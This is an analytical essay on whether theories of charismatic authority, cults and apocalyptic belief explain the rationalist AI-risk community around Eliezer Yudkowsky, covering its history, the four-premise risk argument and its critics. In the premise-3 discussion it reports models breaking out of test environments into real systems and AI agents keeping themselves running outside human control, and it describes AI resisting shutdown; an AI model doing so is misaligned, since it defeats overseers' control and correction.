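# Charismatic authority, cults and millenarianism as readings of the rationalist AI-risk community

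## The rationalist community, its founder and its argument about AI

The rationalist community is a network of people who try to reason better. It grew from essays that the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published in the late 2000s, and from LessWrong, the web forum he founded. The EA Forum's entry *Rationality community* lists Bayesian epistemology (the use of probability theory to weigh evidence), cognitive bias and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) among the community's interests. The community is now best known for its concern with AI risk, the danger that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity.

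Critics often call the community a cult or a doomsday religion gathered around its founder, Yudkowsky. That description draws on three bodies of scholarship: the sociologist Max Weber's theory of charismatic authority (rule that rests on followers' belief in a leader's extraordinary personal qualities), the sociology of new religious movements, and the study of apocalyptic belief. To judge whether it fits, a reader needs to know who the community's members are, how Yudkowsky came to his view, and what the argument about AI is.

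### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky never attended college and taught himself most of what he knows. He began as an enthusiast for the Singularity, the point at which technology produces a mind smarter than any human. In November 1996, aged seventeen, he announced an essay about it in *Sites* (1996), a message to an online mailing list. He offered readers an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Two years later, in the message *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he described finding the idea in a book by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He wrote that his second thought on reading the passage was "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

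In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set 2010 as the target date for completing a self-improving AI and said he would prefer 2005. He was already starting to ask whether such a machine would be benevolent. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length document of 2001, he tried to work out a design that would be, but he did not slow his efforts to build the machine.

Yudkowsky broke with his earlier views on AI in late 2002, as he recounted in a September 2008 essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He had looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and concluded that they would have killed everyone. Until then he had treated the Singularity as something that could not go wrong, and had never felt that "Nature was allowed to kill me." He made it a rule to refuse to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe. On his website he calls everything he wrote up to 2002 "completely obsolete".

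The only source for the change of mind itself is his own later account. Archived messages from the 1990s show his earlier enthusiasm, so the reversal is real, even if his retelling has made the moment of realisation more dramatic. He still expected a smarter-than-human mind to decide humanity's future, but he had changed his view of what would happen by default.

### The institutions

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, on 27 July 2000, the date given in the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its founders first wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI quickly because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Around 2003 they dropped this assumption and turned to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of giving an AI system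 the goals its makers intend.

From about 2006 to 2012 the institute put most of its effort into building a community of people who could think well about such dangers. In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main contributors to a group blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky wrote there almost daily on probability, bias, quantum physics, ethics and AI. The community treats these essays, known as the Sequences, as its founding texts, and MIRI published more than 300 of them as an e-book in 2015. According to the EA Forum's history of LessWrong, Yudkowsky used the essays to start that site in early 2009. He also wrote a long serial, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he finished in March 2015. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, several of MIRI's larger donors first came across the institute through this serial.

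The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), founded in 2011, ran in-person workshops that taught thinking techniques. Activity on LessWrong began to fall around 2013 as Yudkowsky turned to other work and, according to a history on the AI Alignment Forum, prominent writers left for their own blogs. By 2015 activity was a fraction of its peak. A full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017 and in 2021 became Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley where the community gathers.

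Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, grew up alongside the rationalist community and shares many of its members. The history on the AI Alignment Forum lists it among the ideas that came out of LessWrong. This gives LessWrong too much credit, since the charity evaluator GiveWell and a group of philosophers at Oxford came to similar ideas through work on global poverty.

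MIRI did technical research for most of two decades and grew steadily more pessimistic about it. Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote in 2020 that a research push begun in 2017 had largely failed. In 2023 the institute made policy and public communication its priority. According to MIRI (2025), this led to Soares and Yudkowsky's bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, public appearances and meetings with policymakers, and a draft international agreement meant to address the danger.

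### The argument in four premises

The case for AI risk comes in many versions. Most of them rest on these four claims:

1. Machines can come to surpass humans across the board.
2. Training may not give those machines the goals their makers intend.
3. Most goals make power and self-preservation useful.
4. A sufficiently capable system could prevail over human resistance.

If all four hold, people who build such systems with present methods risk losing control of the future, and probably their lives.

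For premise 1, MIRI argues in *The Problem*, its 2025 statement of the case, that human ability is not an upper limit. Yudkowsky gave some physical reasons to the science journalist John Horgan in the interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Nerve fibres carry signals at around a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation at a synapse gives off about a million times as much heat as the physical minimum. He saw no reason to think the brain's software was closer to perfect than its hardware.

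He usually adds a claim about how fast AI could improve. Suppose an AI that can do AI research improves itself by an amount δ, which lets it find a further improvement of kδ, then k²δ, and so on. If k stays constant below 1, the gains shrink and their total approaches δ/(1 − k), which is twice the first gain when k is one half. If k stays at 2, the tenth gain is 512 times the first. The mathematician I. J. Good called this second case an intelligence explosion.

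The objection is that k falls below 1 somewhere near the human level, because each further gain in intelligence takes more work than the last. Yudkowsky answered that computer chess had passed the best humans without any such slowdown. Since then, the evidence for Premise 1 itself has strengthened. In a comment attached to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI describes current systems as performing superhuman feats of software engineering and making breakthroughs in mathematics. The value of k is harder to establish, and the signatories themselves say it is difficult to predict how much automated research will speed up progress. But Premise 1 does not require an intelligence explosion, since slow progress past the human level would also satisfy it.

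Premise 2 starts from how developers make modern AI. Instead of writing out a system's goals, they adjust a very large network until its outputs score well, and many different internal goals could produce the same good scores. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted". The most direct objection is that nobody has shown the problem to be as hard as they think. A review of their book in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, lists the difficulty of alignment among three questions that the book leaves open. The methods developers use to control weaker systems may carry over to stronger ones. Yudkowsky conceded to Horgan that this is conceivable, but thought it improbable.

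For premise 3, the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) draws on work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. It argues that a machine would not need a lust for power to seek resources or resist being switched off, since both would help it reach nearly any goal. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of the book, replies that language models have no goals because they predict the next element in a sequence, and that the parts that plan and act are conventional software that engineers can read. The review's claim that the models cannot act in the world is out of date. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as reported in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). It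 is still unclear whether a system that pushes hard to finish an assigned task has anything like the lasting goals that premise 3 requires.

Hanson has been a serious critic of premise 4 since 2008, when he and Yudkowsky debated it on their shared blog. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools were so good at improving its own tools that it could suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that such a firm had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky replied that the firm would have to be doing something on the order of the invention of animal or human brains. A reader commenting on *The Problem* on LessWrong raises a different doubt, estimating that a takeover is roughly three times less likely if people get about three years to work with near-human systems before any is plainly superhuman. On the option of shutting AI systems down, MIRI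 argued in a late 2026 memo that AI agents will probably soon be able to keep themselves running outside human control.

The premises are worded with "can", "may" and "could", and much of the dispute is about how much stronger those words should be. MIRI reports that its research leadership would put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not act aggressively and soon. That is a very high p(doom), the community's term for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a 41% chance. Reaching 90% would require about 97% on each. So someone can find every premise likely, and be very worried, while thinking Yudkowsky is far too confident.

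### Five circles that critics often merge

Kleske (2026) writes in *Rationalists*, a critical primer on the movement, that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all trace their "intellectual DNA" to this one internet subculture. There is some truth in this. The essayist Sheon Han recalls in *Rat Traps* that an attentive reader of rationalist blogs could watch the group that became Anthropic take shape. But a shared origin does not make these people a single group, and the claims in later sections are hard to assess without distinguishing five circles.

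MIRI, the smallest, is a research nonprofit in Berkeley whose official position is that the world should stop building superhuman AI until it knows how to build it safely.

The rationalist community is much larger and has no official position on anything. Wikipedia's article *Rationalist community* describes its borders as blurry and disputed, even among members. The nearest thing to a census is the 2024 reader survey of the blog Astral Codex Ten. Han found that 35% of respondents chose the label "liberal", 30% "social democratic" and only about 20% "libertarian", although outsiders tend to think of the community as libertarian. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs that have existed at the community's edges.

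Effective altruists have a lot in common with the rationalists, but many of them care mostly about poverty or animals and fund things like malaria nets.

AI-safety researchers work in universities, companies and institutes, and some became concerned about AI risk independently of LessWrong. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI notes that the signatories included the three most cited living scientists.

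Some employees of AI companies share the worry and go on building AI. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which is much less than MIRI wants. A few go further. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, saying that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

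Evidence about one circle does not apply to the next. For example, events in a Berkeley group house do very little to explain why the chief scientist of Meta AI signed a statement.

Horgan, who had called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy, once put the religious suspicion to Yudkowsky directly and asked why it was wrong. "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people," Yudkowsky answered. He added that some people will be escapist whatever the truth about computers turns out to be, so their escapism is weak evidence either way. This is sound as a point about evidence, but most people cannot check the four premises themselves. They have to decide how far to trust those who say they have, and so it matters how a community forms its beliefs and treats its doubters. The questions are therefore how much of this community's conduct the religious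 readings explain, and whether those readings are evidence for or against the four premises.

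## Who calls it a cult, and what they conclude

People who compare AI-risk believers to a cult or a religion often agree on little else. Some are academics, and others invest in AI companies. Some want to slow AI down and others to speed it up. Their tone runs from amusement to fury, but tone is a poor guide to what they are claiming. It is more useful to ask what each of them concludes from the comparison. Most of them draw one or more of these conclusions:

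- **The beliefs are false.** Advanced AI will not kill everyone, or nobody has good reason to think it will.
- **The messengers do not deserve trust**, whatever the truth about AI.
- **The network has conflicts of interest**, so people outside it need to check its work.
- **The pattern is interesting**, and worth describing for its own sake.

Each conclusion needs its own evidence. To show that the beliefs are false, a critic has to find a fault in the argument about AI risk. A case against the people making that argument depends on how they have behaved, and a case about conflicts of interest depends on who funds, employs and dates whom. Critics often argue for one conclusion and leave the reader believing another.

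### Critics before September 2026

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Two of the directors had ties to the rationalist and effective altruist movements. In *What OpenAI shares with Scientology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) described the dispute as "a fight between God and Money", with a "quasi-religious movement" on God's side. Farrell mainly compares the movement's origins with Scientology's. L. Ron Hubbard developed Dianetics, the first version of Scientology, with a science-fiction editor, and Farrell traces the AI-risk debate to the fiction and ideas of Vernor Vinge.

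Farrell himself points out two differences. Machine learning works, unlike the E-meter, the device that Scientologists use in counselling. Scientology also makes money from its beliefs, because believers pay for more counselling, whereas someone who is truly afraid of AI has a reason not to sell it. He ends by doubting that the rationalists' "weird reasons" for slowing AI will lead to good solutions for the problems AI actually causes. His conclusion is about the rationalists themselves, whom he considers poor guides to policy. He also calls the foundation of the debate a blend of "garbage ideas and actual science", but does not say which step of the argument fails. A commenter asked for a case against AI risk that did not depend on who believes in it.

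Another commenter, Bill Benzon, who had looked in on LessWrong for about a decade, disputed the parallel. He regarded Yudkowsky as the central source of the belief system, but wrote that Yudkowsky had "no administrative or coercive force" and that people on the site bluntly questioned his technical knowledge. Scientology has a hierarchy and charges fees, whereas the rationalists, Benzon wrote, have billionaire donors but no single organisation or church.

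In August 2025, The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion*, by the reporter Cade Metz, brought the comparison to a much larger audience. Metz called Lighthaven, the community's Berkeley venue, a "temple" and likened the weekly readings of the Sequences there to Bible study. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, told him that religion is "text and story and ritual" and that all three applied. Greg Epstein, a chaplain at Harvard, pointed to the billions of dollars at stake and asked "how much more cult-y does it have to be". Both tests are easy to meet, since universities and regiments also have texts, stories and rituals, and many lobbies have money and influence.

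Metz took no side in print on whether the beliefs were true. He wrote that the industry was reckoning with the rationalists' "near-religious concerns" whether they were right or wrong. He therefore concluded that the pattern is interesting, and that it is important because the network has influence. He went further in an audio commentary, calling the forecast that AI will soon match the human brain "an argument based on faith".

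A week later, ZMD, a blogger who has also written critically about the rationalists, challenged Metz on this in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*. ZMD objected that an uncertain argument about probabilities is not a leap of faith, and cited a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. Metz replied that trends sometimes slow down or stop. This trend sped up, and in November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

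ZMD also brought up Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI. Hinton's own impression is that the existential threat is above 50%, and he clearly did not get that view from the rationalists' Harry Potter fan fiction. Metz answered, correctly, that many of Hinton's students disagree with him, but disagreement among experts does not show that one side is relying on faith.

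The science writer Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that the beliefs are false. The book begins with Yudkowsky, and Farrell (2025) calls him an "AI guru" in a review of it titled *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*. Becker treats superintelligence, space colonies and immortality as parts of one promise of salvation through technology, and gives scientific reasons to think it will not come true. Those reasons don't depend on whether anyone treats Yudkowsky as a guru, so the religious reading is needed only to explain why people believe in the promise.

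Peter Thiel, an investor who once gave money to Yudkowsky's institute, argues from Christian theology. In private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, he said that the Antichrist would come to power by promising safety from catastrophe, and would use people's fear of technologies such as AI to justify a world government that stops scientific progress. The Washington Post, which reviewed recordings of the lectures, reported that Thiel named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples of such a figure. Thiel concludes that, whether or not AI is dangerous, people who offer protection from extinction should not have the power they would need to provide it. He also has money invested in the technology they want to restrict.

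The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen blamed people who warn about AI risk after an attack on Sam Altman in 2026. He argued that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). AI-safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack, and Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction".

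### The Coxon resignation and the autumn of 2026

The cult charge became part of national politics after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives large models most of their ability. His resignation statement drew more than a hundred million views within a day, according to the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*. He forfeited his equity by leaving two months before it vested. Hubinger, the Anthropic colleague who backed him, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than one in ten. Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" on British television the next day. More than two dozen members of Congress said something had to be done.

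Others doubted the warning. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, called it a psy-op. Some people thought it was a publicity stunt. In *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, the essayist Rebecca Solnit (2026) attributed this suspicion to deep public distrust of the whole industry. Coxon's lost equity is evidence against the simplest version of the publicity-stunt theory, that Coxon acted for money. The loss also fits the tension Farrell described in 2023 between fearing AI and profiting from it.

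By 15 September, senior figures in the Trump administration were attacking effective altruism by name, Scribner (2026) reported for Axios in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The next day an X account with links to the Department of War posted a picture of Trump, fist raised, over the Pentagon. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, an opinion piece in a London student newspaper, gives the caption as "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country." The caption contains no argument about AI and only presents effective altruists as people to distrust. The post was part of a wider meme campaign that cast them as the enemy, according to Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*. The movement also had critics on the left. In The Nation, Futrelle (2026), in *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, called its excesses "far worse"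 than the AI doomerism that Trump had complained about.

Duncan's two essays are the most carefully argued of that autumn. In the first, he describes the community as "a social scene" of overlapping friendships, funding and romantic relationships, and asks whether the public should trust it. Readers objected that the essay was one long personal attack. Duncan (2026) replied in *Who Owns the Machines?* by separating the claim that these people should be trusted to keep AI safe from the claim that AI will very likely kill everyone. He argued that looking into their record to assess the first claim is "a reference check", not an ad hominem. One of his examples is that the Center for Applied Rationality admitted responding inadequately to abuse allegations it considered credible. He concluded that the community "failed to build working safeguards inside their own living rooms".

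This is fair evidence for judging institutions, though a poor record on complaints is weaker evidence about whether someone can test an AI model well. It also applies to the Berkeley community, not to Hinton.

Duncan rejects the second claim separately. He argues that probabilities of doom have "no reference class, no base rate", so they are not measurements. He then puts AI extinction in the same category as a planet-killing asteroid, too improbable to organise policy around. These two points are hard to reconcile. Scientists can estimate asteroid risk from crater counts and sky surveys. If AI forecasts have nothing comparable to calibrate them, a confident low estimate has no more support than a confident high one.

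His case for outside checks is stronger. An engineer who works closely with 150 people in each job and changes jobs every two to four years would have about 600 colleagues in a decade. If each of them also has 600 colleagues, the total is 360,000, roughly the Bay Area's engineering workforce. As Duncan says, this calculation ignores overlap between the groups of colleagues, so it overstates how far one person's contacts reach and understates how closely connected a small scene is. He concludes that oversight by people from this pool is "independent in name only". The same would be true of auditors who socialise with the bankers they audit, and the argument doesn't depend on calling anyone religious.

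Mathur makes a similar point about money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype who funds AI-safety work, holds a stake in Anthropic that could be worth billions when the company goes public. Tallinn defends the investment by saying he made it out of terror, not for profit. He may well be sincere, but he has a conflict of interest whatever his motives.

The science writer Philip Ball rejects the belief in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect that October, but most of his argument concerns who is speaking. He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of debate by cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that reporters asked too little about where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. The real counter-argument, he writes, is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". His argument is a reason to look harder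 at what insiders say, but it cannot by itself show that they are wrong, and Yudkowsky was giving these warnings years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

Gyges (2026) makes the charge most crudely, under the insulting title *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, and concludes that "These people shouldn't make policy." Gyges quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as Roon, who makes the same jibe but adds that he takes what Yudkowsky says "quite seriously". Gyges also reproduces a 2023 post in which Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people at OpenAI interested in advanced AI, and said he might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. The post is good evidence of Yudkowsky's influence, though it describes him speeding up the technology he wants to stop.

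Ball says the industry imposes fear of AI on the public, while Gyges says a Berkeley subculture imposes it on the industry. Each account is only partly right, since ideas and staff have moved in both directions.

Becker's book also reached a new audience that autumn. Farrell (2026) called it a "great book" and reposted his review in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, and the technology critic Ed Zitron had Becker and the computer scientist Cal Newport on his podcast. In November the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, argued about AI doom with the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander.

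### Scholarship and borrowed words

Few of these critics use a theory of religion. Duncan heads his sections "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles". Ball mentions Stephen Hawking's "prophecies" and the "guru-like" respect they received. In *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* (The Washington Post, 2026), Shullenberger calls Yudkowsky an "autodidact and prophet" and compares AI companies to feuding sects. None of the three writers says what a prophet is, so it is hard to know what evidence would count against calling Yudkowsky one.

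Farrell at least acknowledged the gap when he wrote that there was "really great religious sociology to be written" about rationalism, and he did not claim to have written it. Metz quoted a theologian and a chaplain but did not apply a definition. Thiel has a real theological framework, but he uses it as a believer, to identify an enemy.

Scholars have made more use of the idea of apocalypse. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace AI-risk thinking to a family of older ideologies, and Mathur borrows their label for it. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, examines the promise of the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil that machines will free the mind from the body. Domenico Agostini, a scholar of ancient apocalyptic literature, points out in the news feature *AI Apocalypse?* that the Greek word means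 "revelation" and that in the ancient world "apocalyptic is not negative". Ancient apocalyptic texts promised a new world to people in trouble. In that sense, the term suits AI enthusiasts better than it suits people who expect everyone to die.

Members of the community use the vocabulary too. Brennan, a rationalist, put "cults" in the title of an essay based on interviews. Metz told ZMD that people in the community "use stronger language" than he does.

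### How often the religion argument appears in debate

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) offers a rough check on whether the religious comparison is one of the main arguments against AI risk, as the autumn's essays might suggest. The study used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, had said about AI's risks and effects between April 2018 and March 2026. Two models separately extracted each guest's conclusions and the chain of premises behind them, and a third compared the results and produced a final version. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation.

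The models found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The religion argument appeared in one chain, from one speaker. The speaker argued roughly that when believers are asked how AI would cause doom, they make up a mechanism without evidence, which is the kind of error found in religious belief. The speaker concluded that talk of doom resembles a new religion and does harm when it controls regulation. The comparison to religion adds very little to this argument, because if believers do invent their mechanisms, their conclusion has no support whether or not it resembles a religion.

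Other explanations of why people believe in AI risk were also rare. Two speakers blamed a century of robot fiction, and one blamed the status anxiety of clever men. Ten speakers argued that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and five that machines lack the drives that evolution gave to humans. Koçak and colleagues also looked for root disagreements, which would remain if the two sides settled everything else. About two thirds of these concerned causes and forecasts, and only 11% concerned values.

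The sample is limited because Fridman's questions about AI are often technical, so a guest who thinks the rationalists are a cult may never have reason to mention it. A passing joke about prophets would not count as a chain of reasoning. The recordings also stop six months before Coxon resigned, so they miss the period when the cult charge was most common.

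## Weber's theory of charismatic authority, applied to Yudkowsky

Critics who call Yudkowsky a prophet seldom define the word. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, an English translation of part of the posthumous *Economy and Society*, Weber (1922) counted prophets among the leaders who hold what he called charismatic authority. Each element of his theory implies a testable claim about how Yudkowsky's readers would behave if the label fit.

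### Three reasons to obey

Weber defined power as the chance of getting one's way despite resistance. Authority is a narrower concept that applies where people will probably follow someone's commands and believe that the person has a right to give them. Weber distinguished three grounds for that belief.

Under legal authority, people obey impersonal rules, and they obey an official only within the limits of the office. Under traditional authority, they obey a chief whose position custom has made sacred. Under charismatic authority, they obey a particular person because they trust that person's revelation, heroism or example. These are pure types, and Weber expected real cases to mix them. It is therefore better to ask how much of Yudkowsky's position the charismatic type explains than whether he is a charismatic leader.

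Most influence does not count as authority in Weber's sense. His examples of influence without authority include being attractive and being good at sport or discussion. He added that a salon can come very close to the borderline without crossing it. Yudkowsky's influence, which nobody doubts, is therefore not enough to show that he has authority.

Weber also defined obedience strictly, as acting on a command because it is a command, whatever one thinks of its content. Someone who donates to Yudkowsky's institute because they find his argument convincing is therefore not obeying him, as they would be if they followed an instruction of his that they thought was mistaken.

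Weber used the word "charisma" for a quality that followers see in a leader, not for charm in the everyday sense. Whether the leader really has the quality makes no difference to his theory. His examples include Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who he thought might have been a swindler, and Kurt Eisner, an intellectual who led a revolution in Bavaria. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013), a close reading of Weber and his critics, argues that charismatic authority comes more from followers' recognition than from a leader's magnetism. Yudkowsky could therefore be an awkward speaker and still have charismatic authority, and the evidence for it has to come from his readers.

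### What readers recognise in him

In Weber's account, followers recognize the leader freely but feel that doing so is a duty. They are devoted to the leader and to the "normative patterns or order" that the leader reveals. The Sequences, the community's founding texts on how a person ought to think, fit this part of the definition fairly well.

Several of Brennan's interviewees said that the Sequences supply the raw material for a cult. Brennan adds that the readers they attract often want a trustworthy authority to change how they think and then give them a role in saving humanity. In *You're Calling Who A Cult Leader?*, an early LessWrong essay, Yudkowsky worried that he could not tell whether long-time readers agreed with him because he made sense or "because I've developed creepy mind-control powers".

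But Weber thought reason could also overturn old ways of thinking. It can work by changing people's circumstances, or it "intellectualizes the individual". The essays in Yudkowsky's Sequences that teach probability theory and catalogue common errors are meant to do the latter, and readers can check the probability theory without trusting him. Other parts of the Sequences require more trust. For instance, Yudkowsky argues confidently for one interpretation of quantum mechanics, and few of his readers are equipped to judge the argument.

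The Sequences also have less standing outside the rationalist community. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that no single text unifies people who work on AI safety, although they do have "a central figure" in Yudkowsky. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu are hostile sources, since they wrote the essay to answer critics who say their company's work will destroy the world.

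### The claim to be irreplaceable

The best evidence for the charismatic reading is what Yudkowsky has written about himself. On 5 June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin*, a LessWrong post listing 43 points on why humanity is not on course to survive advanced AI. Most are technical, but the last six are about the people working on the problem, and several of those focus on Yudkowsky himself.

Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked out the dangers on his list "using the null string as input", meaning that nobody had prompted him. He said that reading the list could not make anyone a core alignment researcher, and that only someone able to write it unprompted would be "a peer of its author". Twenty-one years after he started, he wrote, humanity "still has only one gamepiece that can do that". He also claimed that funders could not tell good work from bad unless he stood over their shoulders, and that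 most organisations had no plan because he had not taken the time to yell at them.

Yudkowsky's account of his ability to notice lethal problems is close to Weber's description of a gift that ordinary people do not have. Weber wrote that a charismatic group can awaken and test such a gift in recruits but cannot teach it. Yudkowsky says that he does not know how to train his ability into anyone else.

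Other passages in the same list fit Weber's theory badly. Yudkowsky writes that some of his analysis is guaranteed to be mistaken. He says he tried very hard to replace himself before his health got worse, and he treats his failure as a sign that humanity is losing. He thinks that in a world that was going to survive, many people could spot such dangers and doing so would bring no special status, which is not what someone protecting a charismatic position would want.

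*AGI Ruin* is evidence of what Yudkowsky claims, but Weber's test is whether others accept the claim. Many of his readers argued with him. One commenter wrote that many alignment researchers expect gradual progress with plenty of early warnings, and so see no need for the single decisive act that Yudkowsky thinks necessary. The commenter added that Richard Ngo had taken roughly this position in debates with Yudkowsky, and that Paul Christiano probably had too. Two years later, Noosphere89 (2024) went through the list and posted objections on the same site in *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"*.

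Open dissent of this kind is hard to reconcile with Weber's idea that followers have a duty to recognize the leader's charisma. Readers who never comment may still defer to Yudkowsky, but only surveys can measure that.

### Whether anyone obeys

Weber's charismatic leader creates new obligations and demands that followers meet them, which Yudkowsky has mostly not tried to do. According to Brennan, he has kept his distance from community-building projects ranging from the first rationalist group house to Lightcone Infrastructure. He surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and rarely tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction. A few small groups at the community's edges had leaders who demanded much more, but Yudkowsky did not run those groups.

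Yudkowsky's one very important instruction is not to build smarter-than-human AI until someone knows how to do it safely. Many of his readers have done the opposite. Zack M. Davis (2025), who blogs as ZMD and had challenged the reporter Cade Metz over the Lighthaven article, wrote to Metz and accepted the premise of Metz's planned book, that the rationalists' ideas had been a driving force behind the people making DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Even *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025), a hostile piece in the New Statesman, describes Yudkowsky as a key figure in the intellectual underpinnings of the AI industry.

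All three companies started years after Yudkowsky had renounced his earlier, enthusiastic teaching, so these people were not simply following it. They accepted his view that AI would be enormously powerful but ignored his conclusion about what to do. In *AGI Ruin*, he describes the usual response to his pleas as "continued noncompliance". Such noncompliance is the strongest evidence against the charismatic reading.

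Charismatic movements often split, as a Weberian could reply, but Weber thought that when two charismatic claims conflict, only one side can be right, and the other has committed a wrong it must atone for. The rationalist community has mostly not treated AI company staff this way. Some members condemn working at the companies, but company employees still share friends, funders and partners with people who want the companies shut down.

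### Rules, money and proof

The early moderation of LessWrong fits Weber's theory better. Weber wrote that charismatic leaders have no formal rules or precedents and decide each case afresh. Yudkowsky moderated the young site largely at his own discretion, and he banned discussion of Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a vengeful future AI. But any owner of a small forum can do the same. Readers could not restore a post he had deleted, whatever they thought of him, so one can infer little from the ban about why they put up with it.

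Weber also expected charismatic leaders to live on gifts, sometimes very large ones, and to look down on earning a steady income through business. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has always depended on donors, but so do other nonprofits, such as food banks and orchestras. Weber's pure type has no salaries, appointments or careers, whereas MIRI has all three. Patrons also make their own decisions, as Jaan Tallinn did when he invested in Anthropic.

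Weber also describes charismatic authority as hostile to everyday life. A charismatic leader's disciples give up ordinary work and family ties for the mission. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, had some of this spirit. One resident, Mike Blume, told Brennan that he used to get out of bed by reminding himself that the "lightcone" (here, the whole reachable future) depended on it. He was getting up to learn to program, however, and Brennan reports that the house helped him gain skills and a more stable life, which brought him closer to ordinary employment.

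The last test is proof, since Weber wrote that charisma fades when a leader goes too long without success, above all when followers do not benefit. By that standard Yudkowsky's should have faded, because MIRI's leadership said in 2020 that its main research push had largely failed. Yet five years later he had a bestseller. Michael Vassar, who once ran the institute, told Metz in October 2025, in a conversation that Davis published, that Yudkowsky's standing had risen much faster than his record of correct predictions would justify. By contrast, he said, the futurist Ray Kurzweil had made predictions that sounded absurd and came true, but people now heard little about him.

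Someone who favours the charismatic reading could answer that a prophet of doom needs a different kind of proof. On this view, failed research shows that the problem is as hard as he said, and each advance in AI shows that the danger is closer. Yudkowsky sometimes argues this way. Critics used to ask him how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. In *AGI Ruin* he remarks that the question has become less common since AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

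Yudkowsky is right about protein folding. But if failed research and successful technology both count as proof, nothing could count against him, so Weber's test becomes useless. A fairer version would use only forecasts that he stated clearly in advance and that could have turned out wrong.

### Whether the ideas did the work

In an email to Metz in August 2025, Davis argued instead that people came for the ideas. Kurzweil had promised that humans would merge with machines and escape death. That vision fits the "techno-religion" label much better than Yudkowsky's, yet it did not catch on in the same way. In 2012 Kurzweil's Singularity University bought the name of the Singularity Summit conference from Yudkowsky's institute, and Davis says nobody has heard of the conference since.

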